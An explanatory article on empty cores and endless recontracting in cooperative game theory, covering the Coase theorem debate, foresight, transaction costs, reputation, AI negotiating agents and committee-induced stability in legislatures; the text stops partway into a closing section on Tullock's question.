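# Institutions and binding commitments as remedies for endless recontracting

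## Empty cores and endless recontracting

Endless recontracting is an instability in bargaining among three or more parties. It arises when every possible division of a prize leaves some group able to do better on its own, so the parties keep replacing one agreement with another. The problem belongs to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve when their members are free to make deals. It can appear wherever people share gains that nobody could claim alone, as when firms settle who pays for pollution or legislators divide a budget. Economists and political scientists have proposed several remedies: foresight, the cost of making and breaking deals, committee structure, rules on who may propose and when voting ends, and binding contracts. A newer question, which depends on the same theory, is whether AI systems that could verify one another's promises, or merge their goals,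 would escape the problem.

### Coalitions, blocking and the core

The theory starts from a list of how much each possible group of players can secure by acting together. Game theorists call the groups coalitions and the list the characteristic function, written *v*, so *v*(AB) = 10 means that A and B can guarantee themselves a total of 10. Three players can form seven coalitions: each player alone, three pairs, and the group of all three, known as the grand coalition. The list leaves out details such as who speaks first, who trusts whom and what anybody thinks is fair. This section needs only the simplest version, in which a coalition's members can share its total in any proportions, as they could with money.

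Suppose someone proposes a way to divide what all the players can earn together. A coalition blocks that division if all its members can get more by acting alone. They can do this whenever the coalition would earn more on its own than the proposal offers its members in total, since they can share the surplus so that each gains. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can block.

If two players can earn 5 each alone or 20 in total together, every split of the 20 that gives each at least 5 is in the core, even 15 and 5. The core is therefore a standard of stability and has little to do with fairness. With two players, it cannot be empty if they earn at least as much together as apart, because each player's only alternative is to work alone. With a third player, each member of a partnership may also be able to leave for another partner.

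### Dividing a dollar by majority

In divide-the-dollar, three players have a prize of 1, and any two of them can decide how to share it. A single player can secure nothing, while any pair or all three together can secure 1.

The core is empty because two players can always overturn any division of this prize. The three shares add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/3 and the other two players hold at most 2/3 between them. Those two form a majority, so they can take the whole prize and share at least 1/3 more than they had. The equal division is the hardest to upset, but even then any two players hold only 2/3 between them and can move to 1/2 each.

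A sequence of deals can return to its starting point even when every deal makes both of its parties better off. Suppose players 1 and 2 take half each, leaving player 3 with nothing. Player 3 offers player 2 a share of 2/3 and keeps 1/3, which both prefer. Player 1, now with nothing, offers player 3 an even split. Player 2, now with nothing, offers a 2/3 share to player 3 and keeps 1/3. Player 1 again has nothing, so players 1 and 2 both gain by taking half each, and this fourth deal restores the original division. Majority votes over policies can cycle in the same way.

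The core is empty because of the voting rule. *The Core*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses a larger game in which four parties, A to D, vote on how to divide 100 million dollars, and the core is again empty. The slides then raise the required majority to 80 per cent, so that no coalition can win without both A and B. Now any division that gives the whole sum to A and B is in the core. In divide-the-dollar, if player 1 alone had a veto, the only stable division would give player 1 everything, because player 1 and either of the others could reclaim whatever the third player held. Vetoes can therefore produce a core, but in both games the players without one get nothing.

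### Two factories and a laundry

In 1981, Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published a less abstract case to challenge the economist Ronald Coase's well-known claim about bargaining over harms such as pollution. Coase restates their example in full in his reply, *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, which appeared the same year under the same title as their article.

Two factories, A and B, give off smoke that raises the costs of a laundry, C. Operating independently, A earns 3,000 dollars per period, B earns 8,000 and C earns 24,000, for a total of 35,000. Any two firms can earn more together. A and B can earn 15,000 by coordinating or merging. If the laundry pays one factory to stop, A and C together earn 31,000, or B and C together earn 36,000. The third firm's earnings don't change, so a deal between any two firms raises the total for all three to 39,000. The best arrangement is for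 both factories to close. The laundry then earns 40,000, out of which it has to pay the factories' owners, because in this version of the story the law does not hold the factories liable for their smoke.

Aivazian and Callen start with a three-way deal of this kind and follow what happens to it. The table shows one round. Their example doesn't specify how A and C split their gain in the last step, so the table uses an equal split.

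| Agreement in force | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three: both factories close | 4,750 | 9,750 | 25,500 | 40,000 |
| B and C | 3,000 | 10,000 | 26,000 | 39,000 |
| A and B | 5,000 | 10,000 | 24,000 | 39,000 |
| A and C | 6,000 | 8,000 | 25,000 | 39,000 |

Under the three-way deal, B and C receive 35,250 between them but could earn 36,000 as a pair, so they leave, and A falls back to 3,000. A and B now have 13,000 between them and could earn 15,000 together, so A can draw B away from C, the laundry. In this case A leaves B's profit unchanged and takes the whole gain, though a slightly smaller share for A would make both strictly better off. C drops to 24,000. A and C then have 29,000 between them and could earn 31,000 together, and their new deal leaves B with 8,000. B can then approach either of the others, since A and B together now have 1,000 less than they could earn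 as a pair, and B and C have 3,000 less.

From any of the two-firm agreements, all three firms could return to a three-way deal, close the factories and share the missing 1,000 so that each gained. But some pair of firms could then gain by leaving the new deal. Aivazian and Callen concluded that, if bargaining cost nothing, "the inherent instability of all coalitions would result in endless recontracting", a phrase still used for the problem.

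A coalition's gain is its profit minus what its members would earn independently. In thousands of dollars, a firm alone gains 0, A and B gain 15 − 11 = 4, A and C gain 31 − 27 = 4, B and C gain 36 − 32 = 4, and all three gain 40 − 35 = 5. The laundry alone earns eight times as much as factory A alone, but the three firms have identical positions in bargaining over the gains. The game is close to divide-the-dollar, except that the three together can produce more than any pair, which matters later.

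### When is the core empty?

For a division of the gains to survive, every pair must receive at least 4. Write the firms' gains as *a*, *b* and *c*. The three requirements are

*a* + *b* ≥ 4, *a* + *c* ≥ 4, *b* + *c* ≥ 4.

Adding the three requirements counts each firm twice and gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 12, so the firms would need a total gain of at least 6. They have only 5, so no division can meet them all and the core is empty. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, apply the same steps to the original profits and compare the 40,000 available with the 41,000 required.

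If three players each gain nothing alone and all three together gain at least as much as any pair, the core is empty exactly when the total for all three is less than half the sum of the pair values. In divide-the-dollar, the total is 1 and half the sum is 3/2, so the core is empty. The shortfall measures how far a game is from stability. If closing the factories had yielded another 1,000 dollars, exactly one division would have been stable, with 5,000 for A, 10,000 for B and 26,000 for C. In divide-the-dollar, the total would have to grow by half before any division was stable.

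The corresponding result for any number of players is the Bondareva-Shapley condition, which Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley found separately in the 1960s. Each coalition is given a weight of zero or more, so that for every player the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The weights can be read as a timetable in which each player divides one working week among different coalitions. The core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable produces more than the grand coalition would produce by working together all week. Suppose each of the three firms spends half the week with each of the other two. Every pair then operates for half a week and gains 2, so the three pairs gain 6 in total. This is more than the grand coalition's 5, so the core is empty.

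### Where "recontracting" comes from

Francis Ysidro Edgeworth used the word "recontracting" in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), a century before the laundry example, to describe haggling in a market. According to HET Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract*, an account of his theory, a contract in Edgeworth's sense is only a proposed trade, which a party may abandon without the other side's consent to deal with somebody else. An auctioneer recontracts when a higher bid comes in, and a landlord may do so when a lease expires. A party that abandons a contract must have a better deal available, alone or with others, and not just hope for one. This requirement is the idea of blocking. Martin Shubik revived Edgeworth's analysis in 1959 as the theory of the core.

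Edgeworth's difficulty was nearly the opposite of Aivazian and Callen's. He called a contract a final settlement if no recontracting could upset it. Three players dividing a dollar have no such settlement, but Edgeworth found that a market with few traders has too many. In a passage reproduced in HET Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture*, he wrote of "an indefinite number of final settlements", a number that falls as the market approaches perfect competition. Two isolated traders could therefore stop at any of a range of bargains, and no one could predict from theory which one.

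### Why the example troubled the Coase theorem

Coase argued in 1960 that people affected by a harm such as smoke can bargain their way to a good outcome, an argument George Stigler later named the Coase theorem. In the common version, if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on a Pareto optimal arrangement, meaning that no change could make one of them better off without making another worse off. Under the same condition, they will agree on the same use of resources whoever holds the legal rights at the start. The reasoning is hard to fault with one factory and one laundry. If stopping the smoke is worth more to the laundry than emitting it is to the factory, the laundry can pay the factory to stop, or, if the law is on the laundry's side, the factory cannot afford to buy permission to continue.

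With two factories, the legal rule matters. Suppose A and B are liable for their smoke. Guzzini and Palestrini put the damage to the laundry at 16,000 dollars, the difference between the 40,000 it earns in clean air and the 24,000 it earns in smoke. The factories can earn at most 15,000 between them, so they cannot pay for the damage, and they close. This outcome is in the core because the laundry can secure the full 40,000 by insisting on its rights. Without liability, the core is empty. The firms, their technology and the efficient arrangement are the same in both cases, but the arrangement is stable only when the factories are liable.

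Aivazian and Callen inferred that one cannot prove the Coase theorem when the core is empty. Vind (1992), in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, called this a logical mistake. He read the theorem as saying that if the group of all the firms can make any joint decision without cost, then any equilibrium is optimal. That statement is still true when there are no equilibria, because any statement about all the members of an empty set is true. This defence is valid, but it gives up what made the theorem interesting, since a statement about equilibria that do not exist cannot tell a reader whether the factories will close. Vind's title suggests that he saw this. He added that, a few special cases aside, securing both an equilibrium and the theorem would mean stopping pairs and single firms from doing what is best for them unless everyone affected also gained. He thought such a restriction unrealistic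 and very hard to enforce by law.

### Three claims that need separating

Much of the later argument conflates the claims that the core is empty, that agreements keep changing, and that value is lost. These are different kinds of claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Whether the core is empty depends only on the characteristic function, so one can establish it by arithmetic, as above, without knowing how the players behave. The definition of the core doesn't involve time or a sequence of offers.

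The prediction that agreements will keep changing requires assumptions about behavior beyond an empty core. Players must be free to drop a deal at any time, must lose little by doing so, and must take each immediate improvement without considering what will follow. Coase accepted the arithmetic of the three-firm example but disputed the prediction. In divide-the-dollar, too, two players who have each taken half might stop there, out of caution or mutual trust, even though the core is still empty.

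In divide-the-dollar, recontracting only moves money between players, because every deal in the four-step sequence hands out the whole of a fixed prize. No value is lost unless the bargaining itself uses up time or effort. The three firms, however, can lose real output. How much they lose depends on what "endless recontracting" means, and Coase found the phrase unclear. If it means a succession of short-lived deals between pairs, the firms earn 39,000 and lose 1,000 per period. If it means that talks never produce a working agreement, they stay at 35,000 and lose 5,000.

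In *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem*, Aivazian, Callen and McCracken (2009) had people bargain in games with and without a core, under different assignments of property rights. Wasteful agreements and rounds of cycling were both significantly more common when the core was empty, particularly when property rights were ill defined. An empty core therefore seems to make instability and waste more likely among real bargainers. The results do not show that it makes either inevitable, and no laboratory session could last long enough to show that a cycle is endless.

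A binding contract can end recontracting without making the outcome efficient or the core nonempty. If A and B signed a contract that nobody could ever leave or amend, recontracting would stop, but the three firms would go on earning a total of 39,000 dollars when they could have had 40,000, and the core would still be empty.

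## Whether foresight or transaction costs stop recontracting

Recontracting might stop without anyone designing a remedy. Bargainers who look ahead may turn down a deal that will soon fall apart, and in practice every new deal takes time and money. Coase raised both points in his reply to Aivazian and Callen.

### Coase's averages

Coase followed the three firms through a long series of two-firm deals. The pairs signed in a fixed order (B with C, then A with C, then A with B), and each pair split the gain from its new deal equally. By the sixth round, average profits had settled at about 4,333 dollars for A, 9,333 for B and 25,333 for C. Each firm was making about 1,333 dollars per period more than it would have made alone, because some pair was always gaining 4,000 dollars and each firm averaged a third of that.

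Each firm's average income is steady, but its income varies from deal to deal. Once the cycle has settled, a firm that has just missed out gains 1.33 from its next deal, 2.67 from the one after, and then nothing while the other two work together. The exact averages depend on the order of the deals and on how partners split their gains. Coase also listed the starting point as a factor, but when partners split equally, its effect shrinks by a factor of eight in each round. The averages always add up to 4, while a three-way deal yields 5, so the laundry can always propose a three-way deal that gives every firm more than its average in the cycle. An equal split of the 5 would give each firm 1.67.

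All three firms thus have a motive to end the cycle, but this does not make the three-way deal stable. Coase accepted that his argument would have no real importance if the deal fell apart as soon as the firms signed it. He suggested that no firm would leave, because leaving would start a process that ended in lower profits, but he added that he would not insist on this.

Coase had reason to be cautious. Under an equal three-way split, any two firms hold 3.33 between them and could take 2 each as a pair. Whether they should leave depends on what they expect to happen next. If leaving sets off the endless cycle, each will average 1.33 and regret it. If the new pair would last, each keeps 2 and is better off. Coase's own argument suggests that the firms might instead soon tire of the cycle and sign another three-way deal. The pair could then leave without being punished for it, taking 2 each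 for a while before coming back. So the prospect of endless cycling deters firms from leaving only if they would not end the cycle in the way Coase said they could.

### Stable sets

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded cooperative game theory in 1944, defined stability in a way that takes some account of what follows a departure. Their definition applies to a set of divisions. The set is stable if no group can block one division in the set by moving to another in the set and, for every division outside the set, some group can block it by moving to a division inside.

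In divide-the-dollar, the three equal splits between two players form a stable set: (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). A move from one of these to another helps one player, hurts another and leaves the third with the same half, so no majority gains. In any other division, at least two players have less than 1/2, and those two can take half each.

In the earlier cycle of deals, player 2 gave up a half share for player 3's offer of 2/3 and ended up with nothing after the next deal. If player 2 foresees this, they refuse the offer, and the original deal survives even though the core is empty.

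The theory does not determine which two players will share the dollar. This stable set is also not the only one. If player 3's share is fixed at any amount below 1/2 and players 1 and 2 divide the rest in every possible way, the resulting divisions also form a stable set. The same is true if player 1's or player 2's share is fixed instead. Since every division gives at least one player less than 1/2, every division belongs to some stable set.

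The stable set in the three-firm example includes efficient deals. In some of these, two firms gain 2 each and the third gains 1, for the full total of 5. The first two receive what they could earn by splitting equally as a pair, and the third receives what its cooperation adds. The equal three-way split is not in the set because any two firms could leave and take 2 each.

### Looking several moves ahead

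Von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition considers one move at a time, so player 2's reasoning about the offer of 2/3 goes a step beyond it. In 1994, Michael Chwe proposed a definition that includes longer chains of reasoning. *Coalition formation as a dynamic process* (Konishi and Ray, 2003) restates it. One deal indirectly dominates another if a chain of moves leads from the second to the first and every group that moves does at least as well under the final deal as under the deal it abandons. A set of deals is consistent if a deal belongs to it exactly when every possible departure from that deal could lead, directly or through such a chain, to a deal in the set that leaves some member of the departing group no better off than under the original deal. Chwe proved that a largest consistent set exists.

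The weakness of Chwe's largest consistent set is that a bad ending that could follow a move is enough to deter it, however unlikely that ending is. Konishi and Ray give an example with three players who start with 2 each. Players 1 and 2 together, or player 3 alone, can break up this arrangement. Everyone then briefly gets nothing, and the game ends in one of two ways. Either players 1 and 2 get 6 each and player 3 gets nothing, or player 1 gets 1, player 2 gets nothing and player 3 gets 6. The largest consistent set includes the starting arrangement because players 1 and 2 may fear the second ending while player 3 fears the first. But these fears are incompatible if the players agree about the odds. If the first ending has a probability above 1/3, players 1 and 2 both gain on average by breaking up the arrangement. If its probability is below 2/3, player 3 does. Every probability meets at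 least one of these conditions, so patient players who agree about the odds will break up the arrangement.

Konishi and Ray therefore require all players to hold the same beliefs about what will happen. In their model, an agreement binds for one period, and players collect payoffs each period. A group moves to a new deal only if the move does not reduce the value of any member's future payoffs, given how everyone will behave afterwards. They prove that if patient players move predictably and always end at the same deal, wherever they start, that deal must be in the core.

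When the core is empty, foresighted bargaining cannot always end in the same deal, as the three-firm example shows. Suppose the firms always returned to the equal three-way split, which gives each firm 1.67 per period. B and C could leave it and earn 2 each. A alone cannot change what B and C earn, so the firms could return to the split only if B or C joined a move away from their pair. A patient firm would refuse, because it would give up 2 per period for 1.67, and any gain on the way back would be brief. The firms would therefore not return to the split.

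Several deals can sometimes support one another, as the three equal splits of the dollar do. In other games the players never settle. Konishi and Ray describe three people, any two of whom can share a room. In each pair, one person gets 1 and the other gets a smaller amount *a*, while the outsider gets nothing. The person getting *a* can always leave to share a room with the outsider and get 1, which gives the outsider *a*.

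If nobody ever left, the person getting *a* could safely move up to 1 and would do so. If people left at every opportunity, each would average (1 + *a*)/3, and a patient person getting more than 1/2 would rather stay put. When *a* is above 1/2 and the players are patient enough, the only symmetric equilibrium lies between these extremes. The pair breaks up in each period with probability

*p* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *δ*) / [*δ*(2*a* − 1)],

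where *δ*, the discount factor, is the present value of receiving 1 in the next period. If *a* is 0.6, this probability is about 22 per cent when *δ* is 0.9 and 2 per cent when it is 0.99. More patient players change partners less often, but they never stop.

If *a* is 1/2 or less, the firms change partners in every period, however patient they are. Coase's settled cycle has this structure. The two partners gain 2.67 and 1.33, so *a* is 1/2. If those were the only deals on offer, foresight would not make the firms change partners any less often.

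Konishi and Ray assume that behavior depends only on the deal in force, not on how the players reached it. Vartiainen (2011), in *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium*, drops this assumption and proves that bargaining can then always stop. In the room-sharing game, suppose any pair stays together unless someone breaks it up, after which the players make one more change and stop. The player who leaves goes from *a* to 1, but the next change leaves that player out with nothing. The two who make that change both gain from it, so the threat is credible and nobody leaves.

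Any of the three pairs can last under this rule, so who is left out depends on history. The outcome may also be inefficient, as in a game Vartiainen gives where every process of this kind ends inefficiently. Foresight can stop recontracting, but only when the players share an expectation about what happens after a departure from a deal. The theory does not explain how they come to share that expectation, and different expectations support different deals.

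### The cost of making a deal

Coase's other objection was that bargaining always involves transaction costs. He thought studying a world without them was useful only as a step towards studying the real one. Readers took him to mean that realistic costs would make an empty core rare or harmless. Aivazian and Callen responded in 2003 by adding transaction costs to the model.

In their version, as Guzzini and Palestrini set it out, an agreement among *x* players costs *x*ᵏ, with *k* above 1, and a player who works alone pays nothing. Let the three pairs gain *a*, *b* and *c* before costs, and let all three players together gain *d*. A pair's agreement costs 2ᵏ and a three-way agreement costs 3ᵏ, so the core is empty when

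*d* < (*a* + *b* + *c*)/2 + 3ᵏ − (3/2)2ᵏ.

Without costs, the right-hand side is half the sum of the pair values. The last two terms are what the costs add to or subtract from the total that the three players must earn together.

| *k* | Cost for two | Cost for three | Change in the total needed for a core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 1/2 | 1.41 | 1.73 | −0.39 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | +3 |

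When *k* is above 1, the cost per member rises with the size of the group, so transaction costs reduce the gains per member more in a three-way deal than in the competing two-way deals. The core is therefore empty more often than it would be without these costs. Guzzini and Palestrini found that the costs make no difference when the cost per member is the same for any group size (*k* = 1). When the total cost is the same for any agreement (*k* = 0), or rises more slowly than the number of members (*k* between 0 and 1), the core is empty less often, as Coase supposed.

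The dispute therefore depends on how costs grow with the number of members. One argument for *k* above 1 is that two people have one line of communication between them, three people have three and ten people have 45. But a notary's fee may not depend on the number of signatures. Aivazian and Callen conceded that rising costs per member were not necessarily the more reasonable assumption.

Even in the case most favorable to Coase, the costs have to be large. Suppose every agreement among the three firms costs a fixed amount *F*. A pair then keeps 4 − *F* and all three together keep 5 − *F*. A stable three-way division needs

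5 − *F* ≥ (3/2)(4 − *F*), or *F* ≥ 2.

The three firms' joint gain was 1 short of what a stable division requires, and each unit of cost closes only half a unit of that gap. At *F* = 2, the firms spend 2 of their 5, and exactly one division is stable, with 1 for each firm. Since the gains arrive in every period, a single legal bill at the start would not be enough. The cost must take up two-fifths of everything the firms gain over the life of the agreement.

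In divide-the-dollar, a fixed cost does not stop recontracting. Any two players can still claim everything that remains, so a cost of *F* only reduces the prize to 1 − *F*. The core stays empty until the cost equals the whole dollar.

Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, disputes Aivazian and Callen's conclusion more generally. He shows that in three-player games where the whole group can earn more than any pair, whenever the core is empty, some set of positive transaction costs makes it non-empty. For the three firms, he chooses a cost of 3 for the three-way deal and about 2.67 for each pair, which leaves the firms 2 of the original 5 to share. The result refutes the claim that transaction costs can never create a core, but it does not show that lawyers and negotiators charge in the right proportions.

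Robson also argues that the problem is uncommon. If each pair's gain is equally likely to be any fraction of the three-way gain, independently of the others, the core is non-empty five times out of six. That figure assumes a uniform distribution, and nobody has shown that real disputes follow one. His other example is more informative. If merging earned the two factories 12,000 dollars instead of 15,000, the core would not be empty, so the instability in the original case depends on the factories gaining so much by merging.

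Udvari's *When Transaction Costs Restore Efficiency* (2018) goes further, arguing that governments should sometimes avoid making agreements cheaper. In his model, players take turns proposing groups, and each group divides its earnings equally. A small group may form because it earns more per head than all the players would together. A fixed cost reduces earnings per head more in the small group than in the larger one, so it can lead players to form the larger group instead. In the three-firm example, the threshold is again *F* = 2.

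At that cost, the firms would keep 3 in total, less than the 4 a single pair would gain from an inefficient deal without costs. Costs can leave the firms better off when the core is only just empty. If each pair could gain 3.5, a cost of 0.5 would be enough to produce the three-way deal, and the firms would keep 4.5 instead of 3.5. Udvari's model also assumes that a player who joins a group can never receive another offer, which rules out recontracting from the start. He calls this assumption crucial. It keeps players in their agreement, while the costs influence which agreement they make.

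### The cost of leaving one

A cost of leaving a deal works differently, because people pay it only if they leave. Suppose the three firms have agreed to an equal split, and any firm that leaves loses *s*. Two firms that leave together gain 4 − 3.33 = 0.67 before this loss, so an *s* of about 0.33 is enough to keep them. If nobody leaves, the firms keep the whole 5. A cost of leaving also works in divide-the-dollar, where a fixed cost of making agreements failed. Two players who abandon an equal three-way split gain 1/3 between them, so a loss of 1/6 each removes the incentive.

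Guzzini and Palestrini attribute such costs to reputation. They divide each player's cost of reaching an agreement into an ordinary part, which depends on the agreement, and an additional part, which rises with the number of agreements the player has already broken. People who have walked out before find it harder to persuade new partners that they are reliable. Unlike a penalty clause, this additional cost does not have to be written into a contract. If everyone in an agreement consents to replacing it, the replacement does not count as a breach.

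Guzzini and Palestrini prove that if the reputational part is large enough, the three-way deal is stable in Aivazian and Callen's example, even when agreements cost more per member as groups grow. They also show that a two-firm deal will lead to a three-way one, because the partners will not desert each other for the third firm, but all three can agree to replace the deal and share the extra gain. The proof does not show that the firms will make a first agreement, and they say that nobody can be sure of the efficient outcome.

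Their model assumes that a breach damages reputation and does not derive this from the behavior of future partners. This is a serious gap when the core is empty, because the player outside a deal has nothing and may welcome a partner with a bad record. A past breach also reveals little about character if anyone in the same position would have done the same. The reputation argument is more persuasive where players expect to meet many other partners in dealings where reliability is worth paying for.

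Switching costs also protect bad deals. In divide-the-dollar, suppose players 1 and 2 have agreed to take half each. If player 2 left to join player 3, those two would gain 1/2 between them. Only player 2 would be breaking an agreement, so a switching cost of 1/2 cancels that gain and keeps the original pair together. Player 3 gets nothing only because the other two agreed first.

### When AI agents make bargaining cheap

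Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents that negotiate on people's behalf to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. They also expect new frictions such as congestion, and they leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) point out in slides on the same work that many transaction costs are labor costs, which advanced AI could radically lower. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) adds that automating monitoring and verification would change which activities take place inside firms and which take place in markets.

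When transaction costs keep a deal stable, a small reduction in them can make the deal unstable and leave the firms worse off. Suppose the three firms pay the fixed cost *F* in every period. At *F* = 2, their three-way deal is stable and they keep 3. If *F* falls just below 2, the core is empty again. If the firms then cycle through two-firm deals, they keep 4 − *F*, or little more than 2. Their income returns to 3 only when *F* has fallen to 1, and it reaches 4 when bargaining is free.

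If costs take the form that Aivazian and Callen assumed, the effect is reversed. Large groups then bear the highest costs and have the most to gain from software that handles many conversations at once. With such software, some cores that were empty because of these costs would no longer be empty. The core in the three-firm example would remain empty, because it is empty even when bargaining is free.

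AI agents would also bargain faster. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) notes that they can respond in milliseconds and deal with many parties at once. Konishi and Ray's room-sharing game suggests what speed alone would do. Shorter periods between possible moves give partners more chances to separate, but also bring the discount factor closer to 1, which makes partners less likely to use each chance. When *a* is above 1/2, the two effects nearly cancel. With *a* at 0.6 and a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a pair lasts about ten years on average, whether the players can move every day or every millisecond. When *a* is 1/2 or less, players change partners at every opportunity, so they cycle faster when they can bargain faster.

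The effect of reputation is harder to predict. *Beyond the Sum* also notes that agents can be created or terminated instantly. A business whose agent had a record of broken deals could retire it and start another, unless the record followed the business. But Shahidi and colleagues expect AI to make identity checks and contract enforcement cheaper too, which would make a breach easier to trace. As bargaining gets cheaper, penalties for leaving a deal could therefore become weaker or stronger, depending on whether markets require agents to keep a lasting identity.

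## Structure-induced equilibrium: dividing a decision into separate issues

Foresight and transaction costs change which deals people want to make, but everyone remains free to propose any deal. A legislature can limit which proposals are allowed. It can give roads to one committee and schools to another, and require that amendments to a roads bill concern roads. From the late 1970s, some political scientists argued that limits like these explain why majority rule seldom cycles in practice.

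### Majority cycles over two issues

Suppose a council of three members, P, Q and R, decides how much to spend on roads and schools. Each budget is a pair of numbers in millions of dollars, with roads first. P's ideal budget is (1, 1), Q's is (5, 2) and R's is (3, 6). Of any two budgets, each member prefers the one closer to their ideal in a straight line on a graph. Political scientists call such preferences Euclidean.

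If the council voted only on roads, there would be no cycle. P, Q and R want to spend 1, 5 and 3 respectively, and 3 defeats every other amount. P and R vote against anything higher, while Q and R vote against anything lower. With an odd number of voters and a single issue of this kind, the middle position always wins.

A budget of (3, 2) takes the middle position on both issues, but it can still lose. P and R both prefer (2, 2.5), which reduces P's distance from their ideal from 2.24 to 1.80 and R's from 4 to 3.64. Q and R prefer (4, 4) to (2, 2.5), and P and Q prefer (3, 2) to (4, 4). After three majority votes, the council is back where it started, much as the players were after successive pairs had redivided the dollar.

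Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, use median lines to set out when a policy can avoid defeat. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and a policy is unbeaten exactly when every median line passes through it. On the council's graph, the three lines joining the members' ideal points are all median lines, and no point lies on all three, so every budget loses to some other budget. The council would have an unbeaten budget only if the three ideal points lay on one straight line.

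### What McKelvey proved

Cycles over several issues can extend much further than the one above. McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that if voters have Euclidean preferences over two or more dimensions and every policy can be beaten by another, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. The votes can even end at a policy that every voter likes less than the starting point. The council can reach such a policy in three votes, and the table gives each member's distance from their ideal.

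| Budget | P | Q | R | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2), the starting point | 2.24 | 2.00 | 4.00 | |
| (0.5, 3) | 2.06 | 4.61 | 3.91 | P and R |
| (1, 2) | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.47 | P and Q |
| (7, 5) | 7.21 | 3.61 | 4.12 | Q and R |

All three members are worse off at (7, 5) than they were at (3, 2), although a majority approved every step.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result well beyond Euclidean preferences. Assuming only that voters' satisfaction changes continuously with policy and that no two voters have the same preferences in any small region, he found that majority votes could still link almost any two policies.

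The theorem shows that these sequences exist, not that a legislature would follow one. *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) restates the result and makes clear that it depends on having suitable intermediate policies to vote on. Somebody has to find these policies and propose them in the right order. Feld and colleagues list the conditions for this kind of manipulation, most of which McKelvey had recognized. The person setting the agenda must know every voter's preferences. Voters must also act on very small differences, such as the 0.09 that R gains in the first vote above.

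This outcome also requires that voters not look ahead. If P and R knew that (0.5, 3) would lead to (7, 5), they would reject (0.5, 3). The order of votes matters too. Feld and colleagues note that Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts the existing policy into the last vote. The last vote would then be between (7, 5) and (3, 2), and (7, 5) would lose unanimously.

Even with a free choice of agenda, it is harder to move policy away from the center than towards it. Feld and colleagues measure this with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its center is a kind of middle for the whole group, and a smaller circle means the voters are closer to having an unbeaten policy. The council's yolk is centered near (3.1, 2.9) and has a radius of about 1.3. One vote can increase a policy's distance from this center by at most twice the radius, or about 2.6, so it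 would take many votes to reach an extreme budget.

The theorem also does not cover the unusual cases in which an unbeaten policy exists. In those cases, if the number of Euclidean voters is odd, every successful proposal moves policy closer to the unbeaten one. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, study even numbers of voters, starting at four. They prove that when the core is a single policy in the interior of the policy space, a finite sequence of majority votes can reach it from any starting point, even though it may not defeat every other policy in a direct vote.

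### Committees, jurisdictions and amendments

Kenneth Shepsle thought such models left out too much of how organizations make decisions. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), he added three features. A committee system divides the members into smaller groups. A jurisdictional arrangement assigns issues to each group. An amendment control rule determines how far the full body can alter a committee's proposal. Shepsle had legislatures in mind but thought the same concepts applied to many other organizations.

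An outcome is a structure-induced equilibrium if no change the rules allow could replace it. To replace it, a committee would have to propose a change within its own jurisdiction, and a majority of the full body would have to approve the result after any permitted amendments. This is a weaker requirement than being in the core, because the outcome only has to survive the alternatives that can reach a vote.

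Such an equilibrium exists if each jurisdiction covers one issue, amendments must stay within that jurisdiction, and each member's satisfaction rises to a single peak and then falls along any straight line through the space of policies. The space must also be bounded and have no gaps. Each vote then resembles the council's vote on roads alone, and a middle position wins.

On the council, these rules lead to (3, 2). From (4, 4), P and R would vote to reduce roads to 3, and P and Q would vote to reduce schools to 2. The order of the votes doesn't matter, because a member's preferred spending on one issue doesn't depend on the other. At (3, 2), no change to a single figure can win a majority. On roads, only P wants to spend less and only Q wants to spend more. On schools, only P wants to spend less and only R wants to spend more. The budget (2, 2.5) would beat (3, 2), but the rules forbid proposing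 it because it changes both figures at once.

Committees can also keep a policy in place by refusing to act. Cox and McCubbins (1993), in *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, write that committees in this theory can veto legislation within their jurisdictions. Suppose Q alone forms the roads committee and the council now spends 4 on roads. If Q introduces a bill, the others can amend it to 3. Q wants 5 and prefers 4 to 3, so Q introduces nothing. Q can protect any figure between 3 and 7 in the same way, although P and R would both prefer 3. A committee whose offer the others may not amend has a further advantage, because it also controls the proposal.

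The stable outcome also depends on how the rules define the issues. Suppose the council votes first on the total budget and then on the difference between roads and schools. The members' ideal totals are 2, 7 and 9, so the middle total is 7. Their ideal differences, roads minus schools, are 0, 3 and −3, so the middle difference is 0. The council therefore settles at (3.5, 3.5). The members' preferences have not changed, and both this outcome and the earlier one are stable under their own rules. P and Q do better when the council votes on roads and schools separately, while R does better under the new rules. Members therefore have reason to argue about jurisdictions, but the theory assumes they will keep the existing rules.

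### Tullock's question

In 1981, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why legislatures were so stable if the theory of majority rule predicted endless cycling. He observed that laws "remain unchanged for very long periods of time", in a passage quoted in LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should* (2011). LegBranch gives the example of American politicians who promised to repeal a new health care law if voters returned their party to power. It argues that such promises usually fail because a new majority still has to work through the same institutions.

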